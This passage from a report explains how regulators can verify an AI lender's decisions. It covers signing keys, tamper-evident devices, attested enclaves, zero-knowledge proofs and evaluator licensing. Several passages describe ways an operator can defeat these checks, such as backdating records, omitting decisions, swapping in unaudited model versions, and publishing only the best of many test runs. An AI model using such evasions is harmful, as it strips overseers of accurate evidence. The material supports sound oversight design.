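- Neither side could be able to fabricate evidence against the other, or to discredit genuine evidence afterwards.
- A third country had to be able to judge the data for itself.

Encrypting the readings would have satisfied the monitor, but the host could not have read them. The host could have read unencrypted readings authenticated with a shared key, but the monitor also had that key and could have forged readings of an explosion. A public-key signature solves both problems. The sensor signs each unencrypted reading, and everyone gets the verification key, so the host can read and check a message before it leaves the country.

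If the monitor had built the sensor, the host could still say that the monitor had kept a copy of the signing key. A government could also disown inconvenient data by announcing that the official in charge of its key had defected. One precaution was to have the sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Another was for one side to build several devices and let the other pick some to take apart.

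Simmons's main solution was to chain two or more authentication channels, one for each party. The host contributes one, the monitor another, and a third country can add its own. A forgery escapes detection only if all the parties collude, so each has to trust only the part it supplied. A government that leaked its own key to discredit the data would gain little, because the other channels would still authenticate the data. None of the data has to be kept secret from anyone.

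The host's right to read every message also has to cover the signature, because a signature can carry hidden information. Under a US proposal from the Carter years, trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have reported only whether it was occupied. Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so a dishonest sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained the ten bits needed to identify one silo in a thousand. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message prevents this. A lender would have the same interest in preventing hidden messages if a regulator ever asked it to install a sealed signing device next to its customer data.

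Sandia went on to build hardware for signing treaty data, and its 1996 paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended authenticating data at every critical monitoring station. The practice continues, and in April 2026 CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught staff from the treaty's monitoring stations to generate key pairs and install the corresponding certificates.

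### Who should control the signing key

Most AI operators would naturally keep the signing key on their own servers, next to the software that makes the decisions. A lender that does this can sign a score of 588 in November and date it March 3.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs what it receives but never releases the key, so a thief can't copy it. An ordinary module will still sign a record that the lender has backdated. A module with its own clock and counter can expose the backdating if it adds the time and the next number to everything it signs. The altered record would then carry a November time and a number some 660,000 higher than the March records around it.

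| Who controls the signing key | What stops a backdated record | How the lender could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The lender, on its own servers | Only the lender's internal rules | Sign anything, with any date |
| A sealed module with its own clock and counter | The module adds the real time and the next number | Send it a false score on the day, or send it nothing |
| An outside body | The body refuses to backdate | The same, or collude with the body |
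| The lender and an outside body, each with its own key | Both would have to sign | The same, or collude with the body |

The last row is Simmons's arrangement. Its advantage over the third row is that the outside body cannot forge the lender's records either, so the lender might reasonably insist on it. The outside body can sign hashes of the records, so it does not need to see anyone's credit history.

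### False verification keys

A signature check can also mislead a regulator who uses the wrong verification key. Suppose the lender creates a new key pair in November, signs the record containing 588, and sends the regulator the record, the signature and "our verification key". The check succeeds, but it shows only that whoever sent the key also made the signature.

The regulator has to get the lender's verification key separately from the signatures it will check, and before any dispute. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 never accepts a key just because it arrived with a signature. The safest course is to register the key when the regulator first authorises the credit model, and to accept a replacement only through a fixed procedure. When there are many operators, an authority can instead issue certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a given company. The regulator then has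 to store only the authority's key. But anyone who controls the authority can certify a false key, so Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, treats trust in how keys are generated and distributed as a separate problem.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an unnamed organisation certified its sensors' signing keys from 1999. It monitored the environment for governments that did not trust one another, and none of them would let the organisation vouch for the data on their behalf. Sensors signed their data as close to the source as possible. Before the certificate authority would certify a sensor's key, several officers had to request the same certificate, and nobody could work alone with the critical equipment. Some underground and underwater detectors were too limited to produce a standard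 certificate request, which includes proof that the sender has the matching signing key, so observers went to the site, read the public key from the detector and sent it on in signed messages.

The designers considered splitting the authority's signing key mathematically, as an escrow agent might split a decryption key, but gave up the idea because many governments wanted a particular US signature standard that had no practical split version at the time. Requiring several officials to approve each certificate achieved something similar administratively. It also took more work, with at least six contractors around the world working on the specifications. For a lender, approval by the lender, the regulator and one outside party would probably be enough.

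### After a key is stolen

Anyone who steals the lender's signing key can forge any record the lender could have signed. Three measures limit the damage, but each is weaker than it first appears.

The lender can rotate its keys, replacing the pair at regular intervals and destroying the old signing key. If a key is valid for a year, someone who steals it can forge records for a period covering a million decisions. With monthly keys, that falls to about 83,000 decisions, and with daily keys to about 2,700. Engineers have long been able to rotate keys remotely. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a command for changing a test-ban station's key pair and having the station report the new verification key.

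The lender can also revoke a stolen key by announcing that signatures made after a given date should not be trusted. However, whoever signs a record also writes its date, so a thief can choose an earlier one. Once a key has leaked, the regulator can rely only on records that an outsider had already seen, through a timestamp, a deposit or a copy in the auditor's files. A dishonest lender could also use revocation as an excuse, reporting a theft in November to disown the record with 612. The regulator should therefore continue to accept any signature that an outsider can date to before the reported theft.

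Forward security protects past signatures from forgery even if the current signing key leaks. In the simplest version, the lender's signing device generates 365 key pairs at the start of the year and gives the regulator all the verification keys, which total about 12 kilobytes. Each midnight, the device deletes the signing key for the day that has just ended. A thief who breaks in on November 1 can steal the signing keys for the rest of the year but can't forge a signature for March 3. More compact schemes derive each day's signing key from the previous one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and keep a single verification key throughout.

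This assumes that the device deletes its old keys. A lender that secretly keeps copies can sign records for March 3 at any later time, so forward security protects an honest lender from thieves but not the regulator from a dishonest lender. The regulator is protected only if the lender cannot copy the keys.

### Cash registers and tachographs

Two European systems already rely on signing devices held by businesses that have reasons to cheat. Germany requires such a device for electronic cash registers, and the EU requires digital tachographs, which record driving and rest times, in new heavy trucks and coaches.

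| | German cash registers | EU digital tachographs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 2.1 million registers, according to the estimate behind the law | Millions of vehicles, with the device compulsory in new ones since May 2006 |
| What signs the data | A certified security device attached to the register | The unit in the vehicle, and the driver's card |
| What inspectors can read without the company's help | Any receipt a customer has | About a year of data in the vehicle, and recent weeks on the driver's card |
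| Common way to cheat | Leave a sale out of the register | Interfere with the sensor that detects motion |

The German scheme began after federal auditors warned that tax offices could no longer detect false figures for cash takings in the newest registers, whose software could delete sales without a trace. The auditors recommended adding a tamper-proof component, according to a report by Germany's national metrology institute, PTB (2013). PTB explains that its own design, INSIKA, put the signing key on a smart card so that the shopkeeper could not extract it.

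The law that followed in 2016 kept the idea behind INSIKA but did not prescribe the system itself. According to a statement on the bill by the federal cybersecurity office, BSI, its main elements are that businesses must record each transaction individually, completely and promptly, protect the records with a certified device, and keep them ready for unannounced inspections. Under a regulation, the *Kassensicherungsverordnung*, the device's security module, not the till software, sets each transaction's start and end times, number and check value. Numbers run in sequence so that gaps are visible. If a credit model's records went through such a module, the lender could not give its altered record a March date.

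Businesses must also register their tills with the tax office and give customers receipts, according to a chambers of commerce guide, DIHK (2025). An inspector can buy a coffee without identifying herself, keep the receipt and later look for the sale in the shop's log. She needs the business to export the whole log, but she can read it without the till manufacturer's software because BSI specifies a standard data format and export interface for every device.

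Inspections are the weak point, because signatures deter nobody unless someone checks them. Germany aimed to check 2.4% of its businesses each year, or about 190,000, but between 2018 and 2023 it never checked more than about 15,000 in a year. At that rate, if inspectors chose at random from 7.8 million businesses, the average one could expect a visit every 520 years. Saxony's audit office, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, put the state's possible tax losses at about €500 million a year. Its *Prüfung durch die Finanzämter nach § 146b AO (Kassen-Nachschau)* (2023) found that the checks work but happen too rarely to have a broad effect. The law also did not require businesses to use an electronic register, and cash that goes into an open drawer produces no record to sign.

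Tachograph inspectors depend much less on the company. EU Regulation 165/2014 provides for separate smart cards for drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors. An inspector's control card opens the tachograph's whole memory, including data that a haulier has locked against other companies. The card only gives access to the data, so the inspector checks it afterwards with the vehicle unit's verification key. A national authority certifies that key, and a European root authority, run by the Commission's research centre, certifies the national authority's key.

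Haulage companies have mostly tampered with the data going into the tachograph. A magnet placed near the motion sensor on the gearbox can stop its signal, and the tachograph then produces a validly signed record of a resting driver while the truck is doing 80 kilometres an hour. Regulators responded by requiring a second, independent source of motion data. Newer models also record the vehicle's position by satellite and can send signs of possible tampering, such as sensor faults and power interruptions, to a roadside inspector while the truck is moving. Inspectors may use this data only to decide which trucks to stop. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on it, and inspectors must delete it within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse.

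An AI lender could have both weaknesses. It could make some decisions outside the recorded system, as a shopkeeper can put cash in the drawer without ringing up the sale, or it could feed false data to a signer that works perfectly. Of the two remedies, the tachograph's is more likely to work for a lender, because it adds a second source that the company doesn't control. That source could be the credit bureau.

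### Signed receipts for AI decisions

Several engineers have proposed formats for signed AI receipts that anyone can check without contacting the company that issued them. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes one of the simplest. Each receipt is a small file with twelve required fields, including the organisation, the model, a hash of the request, the policies applied, the outcome, the time and the signature.

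The checker first confirms that the receipt has all the required fields and no unknown ones. It then compares the verification key in the receipt with one it obtained separately, rewrites the receipt in a standard form and tests the signature. The standard form is necessary because two programs can write the same content differently. One may write the number 1 as "1.0", or replace the "ü" in an applicant's name with a numerical code, and the hash will then differ even though the content is the same. Chueayen publishes sets of valid and invalid receipts so that programmers can test their software.

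The format would not help much with decision 4071, because it has no field for the model's answer. Its outcome field shows only whether a request was allowed to reach the model. The lender's receipt from March 3 would read "ALLOWED", and it would still verify after someone had changed the score from 612 to 588. The lender cannot add a field for the score, because checkers must reject receipts with unknown fields.

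An outsider could recover a predictable request from its hash by guessing, so Chueayen tells companies to treat the hash as potentially personal data. A company can mix a secret key into the hash to prevent this, but then an outsider who has the original request cannot check it against the receipt.

Chueayen's document and Kamimura's broader framework are still individual internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and not standards. Each lapses after six months unless its author renews it, Kamimura's on January 22, 2027 and Chueayen's on February 9. Chueayen lists three related drafts, which cover AI agents' actions, access control between machines, and models running in secure enclaves. The drafts don't all encode records in the same way, so a regulator might need a different checking program for each lender. Germany avoided this problem by prescribing one format for every till.

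The proposals also do not settle who looks after the keys. Chueayen leaves the distribution, rotation and revocation of keys to other mechanisms, and acknowledges that the theft of a key years later would cast doubt on old receipts. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not yet have rotation or revocation. Both proposals would need these before anyone could rely on them for a ten-year record.

If the lender controls the signer, a valid receipt shows that the lender, or someone with its key, made the claims in it. The lender chooses its timestamp. Chueayen's format lets an issuer link each receipt to the previous one, but the links are optional, and an issuer can leave a decision out of the chain. The lender's software fills in the model name, so a regulator who wants to know which version ran needs evidence about the computation itself.

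## Proving results about data and models the auditor never sees

A regulator who doubts the model name on a receipt could rerun the decision, but would need a copy of the model and the applicant's file. Other claims concern all applicants, for example that the lender's approval rates for two groups differ by no more than three percentage points. To check that directly, the regulator would need a million people's financial data. The lender has good reasons not to hand over the data or the model.

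An auditor can answer such questions in three ways without receiving the data or the model. In remote execution, the operator runs the auditor's code on its own data and releases only the answer. In an enclave audit, the code runs on the model and the data inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor where the processor's owner cannot see or alter the running program. In a zero-knowledge audit, the operator does the calculation and provides a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

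| Method | What stays hidden | What the auditor gets proof of | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | The operator's data and model, apart from what the answer reveals | Nothing, since the operator reports the answer | The operator, to load the real data and run the approved code |
| Secure enclave | The model from the auditor, and the test questions from the operator | That a known program, given files with known hashes, produced the result | The chip makers, and whoever checked the enclave's software |
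| Zero-knowledge proof | The model, the data or both | That a stated calculation on committed data gives the stated result | The mathematics and the proof software, and in some schemes the people who set it up |

### Running the auditor's code on the operator's data

Remote execution resembles an older practice at the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers enter a secure building without electronic devices and write their analysis on a computer there. Staff then review the code, run it and send out the results. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes how to do much the same over the internet with PySyft, the group's free software. The operator loads its real data onto a server and publishes a mock version with the same structure but invented contents. The auditor writes her code against the mock data and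 submits it. If the operator approves, the server runs the code on the real data and she downloads the answer. An ordinary programming interface would also keep the data on the operator's server, but she could use it to answer only the questions its designers anticipated.

An answer can itself give data away. If the auditor asks for the average score of everyone refused on March 3 in one small town, and only one person there applied, the average is that person's score. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible answers,

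Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S]

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the usual noise has an average size of 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 the count is off by about 10. That hardly matters in a count of 400,000 refusals, but it can hide a group of five. The ε values of successive questions add up, so the operator sets a total budget, and once the auditor has used it up, they can ask no more questions. An operator can therefore restrict an audit by setting a small budget.

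The best-known trial, which ended in November 2023, took place under the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, four outside researchers got access to recommendation data at Dailymotion and LinkedIn.

At Dailymotion, the researchers examined whether the site's algorithms gave extra promotion to sexually suggestive videos. They submitted their code with an explanation of the method, and the company reviewed it and let it run. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. At LinkedIn, the researchers studied how the algorithm spread job postings across industries and how evenly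 it distributed content. According to OpenDP, the project behind the differential privacy software, they queried about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed during one session, with a privacy budget that LinkedIn set. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations.

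These are real findings about live systems, and the work needed much less legal review than usual because the researchers never saw the data. But Dailymotion supplied the data, approved the question and ran the server, so the researchers could not have detected a missing batch of videos. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs and swapped models as a possible future feature, and note that in every deployment until then the operator could veto any question. They suggest that legislation should require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

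### How an enclave vouches for a calculation

An enclave lets the auditor check that the approved code ran without relying on the operator's word. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates for the matching verification keys. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip then signs the list of hashes. Checking this signed list from a distance is called remote attestation.

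Before sending anything, the auditor gives the enclave a fresh random number to include in the signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. She checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software she expects. The statement also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created, so she can send files that only this enclave can open. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company that owns the computer cannot read it.

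A hash is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what software it stands for. The developers therefore need to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash. Somebody also has to read the code, because a program that leaks the lender's data would still get a valid attestation.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with what they run, and manufacturers have responded with fixes. An auditor can refuse any chip whose internal software is older than a version she chooses, but she cannot rule out unreported flaws. She also has to trust the manufacturer to guard the keys that sign its certificates.

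### From agreed test code to an applicant's proof

An attestation covers one run of one program. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, chain several of them together, so that a customer can confirm that the model answering her is one that passed an audit. For the lender, the protocol would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions, which the lender does not see.
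2. If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the lender sends it, encrypted, to a preparatory enclave that shrinks it by storing its numbers less precisely. This enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
3. A fresh enclave starts for the audit, creates a key pair, and signs a statement of its software and its public key. The lender and the auditor each check this statement.
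4. The lender encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither party's code can tamper with the rest. The test produces a single overall result, R.
6. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to R, and publishes it in the log. It does not publish the files themselves.
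7. To serve customers, another enclave fetches the published statements. The lender loads its model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one.
8. An applicant sends her details, encrypted, and gets back an answer x with a statement that links the model, the result R, her input p and x.

Under this protocol, the applicant refused a loan on March 3 would have had strong evidence from the start, because she would have held both the refusal letter and a statement that the audited model had scored her at 612. She could have taken both to the regulator that week. If the fault was in the software that turns scores into letters, which might run outside the enclave, the statement would have helped to locate it.

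Step 2 proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. A lender that audits the small model and deploys the large one is therefore asking the regulator to accept the small model's results as an approximation of the large one's.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a multiple-choice knowledge test, a summarisation task, and a test for toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

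| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave audit cost $5.80. The same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, so the audit cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU multiple as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the added cost of the enclave. The enclave was also 110 times slower than the GPU, taking about 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens instead of 8 minutes.

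Most of that penalty comes from the larger rented machine the enclave needed, which doubled its price, rather than from secrecy. On the same number of cores, the enclave ran only 10% slower than an unprotected program. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, 7.5 percentage points below the 16-bit model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a smaller limit on text length.

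### GPU enclaves in 2026

Putting the GPU inside the enclave removes most of the overhead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) reports that outsiders tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this way on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

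Evaluators hide their questions because a company that sees them may train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. They say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but that is Nvidia's figure from 2023, not a measurement from the pilot. Schnabl and colleagues had predicted that GPU enclaves would have an overhead of about five times at best.

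In the pilot, Google did not want to reveal all the software that runs its model, but an evaluator cannot approve a program she is not allowed to read. The plan was to let each side redact parts of its code, provided those parts called only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. But Google's software relied on proprietary functions that were too hard to replace, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

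These gaps matter because Google was the cloud company in the pilot as well as the audited company, the author of the uninspected code and the verifier of the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. The arrangement probably protected well against prompts entering Google's training data by accident. It was much weaker against a company determined to cheat, so the lender's regulator should insist on a different cloud provider.

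The other limit is model size. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, which 40 billion parameters would fill at two bytes each, leaving no room for the computation itself. A credit model would fit easily on one such chip, but a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as a next step. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also used a single H100. Intel's tools attested the main processor and Nvidia's service attested the GPU, so a user had to trust both manufacturers.

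The human steps now take longer than the automated ones. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed an evaluation using a public model, GPT-2, and five biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026. Standard procedures would help, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations with protected data, partly to inform voluntary standards.

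An enclave also doesn't stop an operator from publishing only its best result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that privately tested 27 variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If each of 27 variants had a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. The enclave's software should therefore log every run. It should record the start as well as the result, because the host can switch off the enclave before a bad score comes out.

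### How a zero-knowledge audit works

The lender can run a zero-knowledge audit on its own computers, without a special chip. Suppose its model multiplies an applicant's two inputs, 104 and 60, by secret weights of 3 and 5, and adds the results to get 312 + 300 = 612. The lender wants to prove the score without revealing the weights. Proving that it knows some weights that give 612 would not show that it used the model's weights, because 18 and −21 also give 612. So the lender publishes a commitment to its weights beforehand, then proves that the same secret weights match the commitment and turn 104 and 60 into 612.

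*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the general statement as C(x, w) = y. C is the calculation, broken down into additions and multiplications of remainders after division by a large prime p. The public input x includes the commitment, w is the secret, and y is the public result. The lender proves that it knows a w that makes the equation true. Neural networks also contain steps that are neither sums nor products, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For those, the lender proves that each input-output pair appears in a table computed in advance.

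The auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation. The lender's software encodes the record of every step as polynomials and commits to them. If all the steps are correct, certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d of the p possible points, so testing them at one random point exposes a false record with a probability of at least 1 − d/p. With d at about a million and p at about 10⁷⁶, a false record would pass roughly once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. The lender must not know the test point when it commits, so the software derives the point from a hash of the commitments. This also lets the auditor check the proof file months later without contacting the lender.

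Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps to manage such audits, using a financial institution's credit scoring as the example. During setup, the software compiles the model into a circuit and hashes the result. The institution then sends the auditor a verification key, and later a proof for the decision under audit. The auditor also receives the model's hash and the Merkle root of the approved inputs, but no weights or customer data.

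Some schemes, including those tested, begin with a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Running the setup in public with many participants reduces this risk. A large quantum computer could also break these schemes. Other schemes avoid both weaknesses, but their proofs are larger and take longer to check.

### Proving times and model sizes

ZKMLOps ran on an Apple M4 Pro workstation. For larger models, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) collects the results of other systems. The table combines both sets of results. The hardware differs, so the times give only a rough idea of what is feasible.

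| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | Credit model, 7,800 parameters | One decision | 0.74 seconds |
| ZKMLOps | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | One classification | 7.8 seconds |
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | One run of the model | About an hour |
| zkLLM | Language model, 13 billion parameters | One run of the model | Under 15 minutes |
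| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion parameters | One step of fine-tuning | About 250 seconds |

The credit model normally takes 6.7 microseconds to make a decision, so proving a decision takes about 110,000 times as long as making it. That is still practical for a lender. One workstation could prove all one million of its decisions from a year in less than nine days, and each proof takes 0.15 seconds to check. If the regulator instead picked 1,000 decisions at random after the lender had committed to all of them, proving those would take about 12 minutes. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend sampling for continuous streams, and full proofs for single decisions that somebody may need to check long afterwards, which would include decision 4071.

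The method is still slow for language models. At 15 minutes a run, a 500-prompt benchmark on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about five days, even if each prompt needed only one run. The leading models are far larger. Small models are a poor guide to how the time will grow with model size. In ZKMLOps, image models with 0.4 million and 3.5 million parameters both took just under 8 seconds because the software had padded them to the same circuit size.

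The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one the lender uses. Ordinary computers round numbers as they calculate, but the circuits need exact arithmetic, so the software first converts the model's numbers to a fixed precision. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the resulting error as up to one part in a thousand. At the lender's threshold of 600, that is at most 0.6 points, so an applicant very near it could get a different outcome from the circuit than from the live model.

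### Tying the audited model to the one in use

A lender could keep proving favorable results about version 7 of its model while its customers get version 8. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Their proofs cover the files that match a published hash but do not show which files are running in production. To close the gap, evidence about live decisions has to include the hash from the audit.

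Schnabl and colleagues do this with the enclave that serves customers, which runs only a model with the right hash and attaches that hash to every answer. The zero-knowledge equivalent is a proof for individual live decisions. For example, the regulator names decision 4071, and the lender must prove that the audited model turns that applicant's data into the score on her receipt. If the lender used a different model for some decisions and its outputs differed, random checks would expose this at the same rate as random receipts expose omissions, provided that the lender committed to its decisions before the regulator chose which ones to check. A signed log of which model files the lender loaded is easier to produce but weaker evidence, because the lender's own software writes it.

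In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) extend the link back to the training data. They note that even a trusted auditor with full access can get a distorted result if the parties give her different data from what they originally used. Their system, Arc, creates a receipt at training that ties the model to its data, and extends it at each prediction to cover the customer's input and result. The customer keeps the receipt and can later request an audit. Several computers run by different parties then carry out the audit jointly on data that none of them can read alone, using the receipt to check whether everyone has supplied their original files. Arc's consistency check was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they compared it with.

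None of this forces the lender to send every application through the audited system. It could run a second model on an ordinary server for some applicants, who would then receive no attestation. A regulator can require a valid attestation with every refusal letter and penalise any refusal that lacks one. Applicants would need an app to check the attestation, since few people will compare hashes. Any change to the model, including retraining, changes its hash, so the audit result does not carry over to the next version. A lender that updates its model every week needs a new audit every week.

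### A valid proof about a dishonest dataset

Suppose the law limits the difference between two groups' approval rates to three percentage points. A lender receives 500,000 applications from each group and approves 310,000 from group A and 290,000 from group B. The rates are 62% and 58%, so the lender has broken the law. Before committing to the year's data, the lender removes 10,000 refusals from group B. Group B's rate becomes 290,000 out of 490,000, or 59.2%, and the difference shrinks to 2.8 points.

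The lender can now give a valid zero-knowledge proof that the difference is below three points. The statement is true of the committed dataset, and the commitment shows that nobody has altered the dataset since. But cryptographic checks cover only the data they are given, so they cannot reveal that 10,000 people are missing. An enclave would calculate and sign the same 2.8-point difference, and so would a server running the auditor's code. The calculation also takes the group labels as given, so a lender could get the same effect by moving refused applicants from one group to the other.

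The remedies have to come from outside the proof. If the lender commits to its decisions every night, it has to choose which ones to leave out before it knows what the auditor will ask. The regulator can also sample applicants' receipts, as it would to find gaps in a log. It then has the lender show with a Merkle proof that each of those decisions is in the dataset behind the result, without revealing the rest of the data.

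An auditor may also hide her test questions from the lender, in which case everyone else has to trust that the questions were fair. Schnabl and colleagues have the regulator agree to them beforehand, so at least one public body has read them.

### Whether the auditor can stay at home

Beers and Toner argue that privacy, security and intellectual property no longer give companies a conclusive reason to refuse outside researchers. They are largely right about questions that an auditor can write down in advance. She can measure a gap in approval rates or score a model on a fixed set of prompts without an on-site visit, and the pilots at Dailymotion and Google answered questions of both kinds. An enclave might even give her more access than a visit would, because her code could read the model's internal layers without her holding the weights. Reading those layers helped to expose substituted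 answers in experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

Investigations rarely consist only of such questions. METR's investigators extended their visit to OpenAI because they noticed gaps in the data, and they also questioned the company's researchers. With remote execution, they would have needed OpenAI's approval for each new question. An enclave programmed to release only one overall result would have given them no reason to suspect that the sample was skewed.

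Even the most ambitious proposal for verification by proof requires an auditor to visit the company's site. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a company to prove how it trained a frontier model, including how much computing power it used. The company would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and intermediate results during training, and later prove that randomly chosen steps were correct. Because a company could fabricate a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, the auditor would also install a device on the cables between the company's machines to record the traffic independently. The researchers estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working version is about three years away, with thirteen open problems to solve first.

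The evidence therefore suggests that these methods can narrow a site visit, sometimes considerably, but not replace it. At the lender, an auditor with valid proofs would not need to copy the database, test the model or review a million decisions in a locked room. She would still need to check whether any application can reach a decision without passing through the audited system, trace some of the credit bureau's entries to the lender's log, and ask the loan officers how often they override the score.

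## Certifying and licensing third-party evaluators

Suppose every check on decision 4071 succeeds, confirming that the record is the original, that the audited model produced the score of 612, and that the lender refused the loan anyway. The regulator still doesn't know whether the lender broke its own rule, because a fraud warning may have justified the refusal. The record also doesn't show whether a fault affected one applicant or thousands. Someone has to decide which other records to request, which explanation fits them, and how serious any fault is.

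Someone also has to judge what test results mean. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 2.8 percentage points, but a lender that approves both groups about equally often may still charge one of them more. Judging results is harder with general-purpose models. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

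The applicant can't repeat the evaluator's judgement, and the regulator may not have the staff to try, so both need some reason to trust the evaluator.

### Certification, accreditation and licensing

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, but they describe different decisions:

- **Certification** is a statement that a company, product or person meets a standard. When the subject is a company, it mainly tests procedure.
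- **Accreditation** is a statement that a certifier, laboratory or auditor can do a particular kind of assessment. It mainly tests competence.
- **Licensing** is legal permission to do the work. It tests whatever the law requires, and recent US proposals put particular weight on independence from the AI industry.

An evaluator that loses its accreditation may lose customers, but one that loses a compulsory licence has to stop working.

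International standards already exist for managing AI systems and for certifying that management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how staff assess risks. Private certifiers check companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers, such as the knowledge their audit teams need, and a national accreditation body can check the certifiers against it.

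If the lender had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the applicant would know that a certifier had found a working system for managing AI. A good management system should make it more likely that somebody notices the software fault, but the certificate doesn't cover individual decisions, so she still wouldn't know whether her own score was right.

California has adopted two further forms of approval. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. No company has to hire an IVO. But in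 a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

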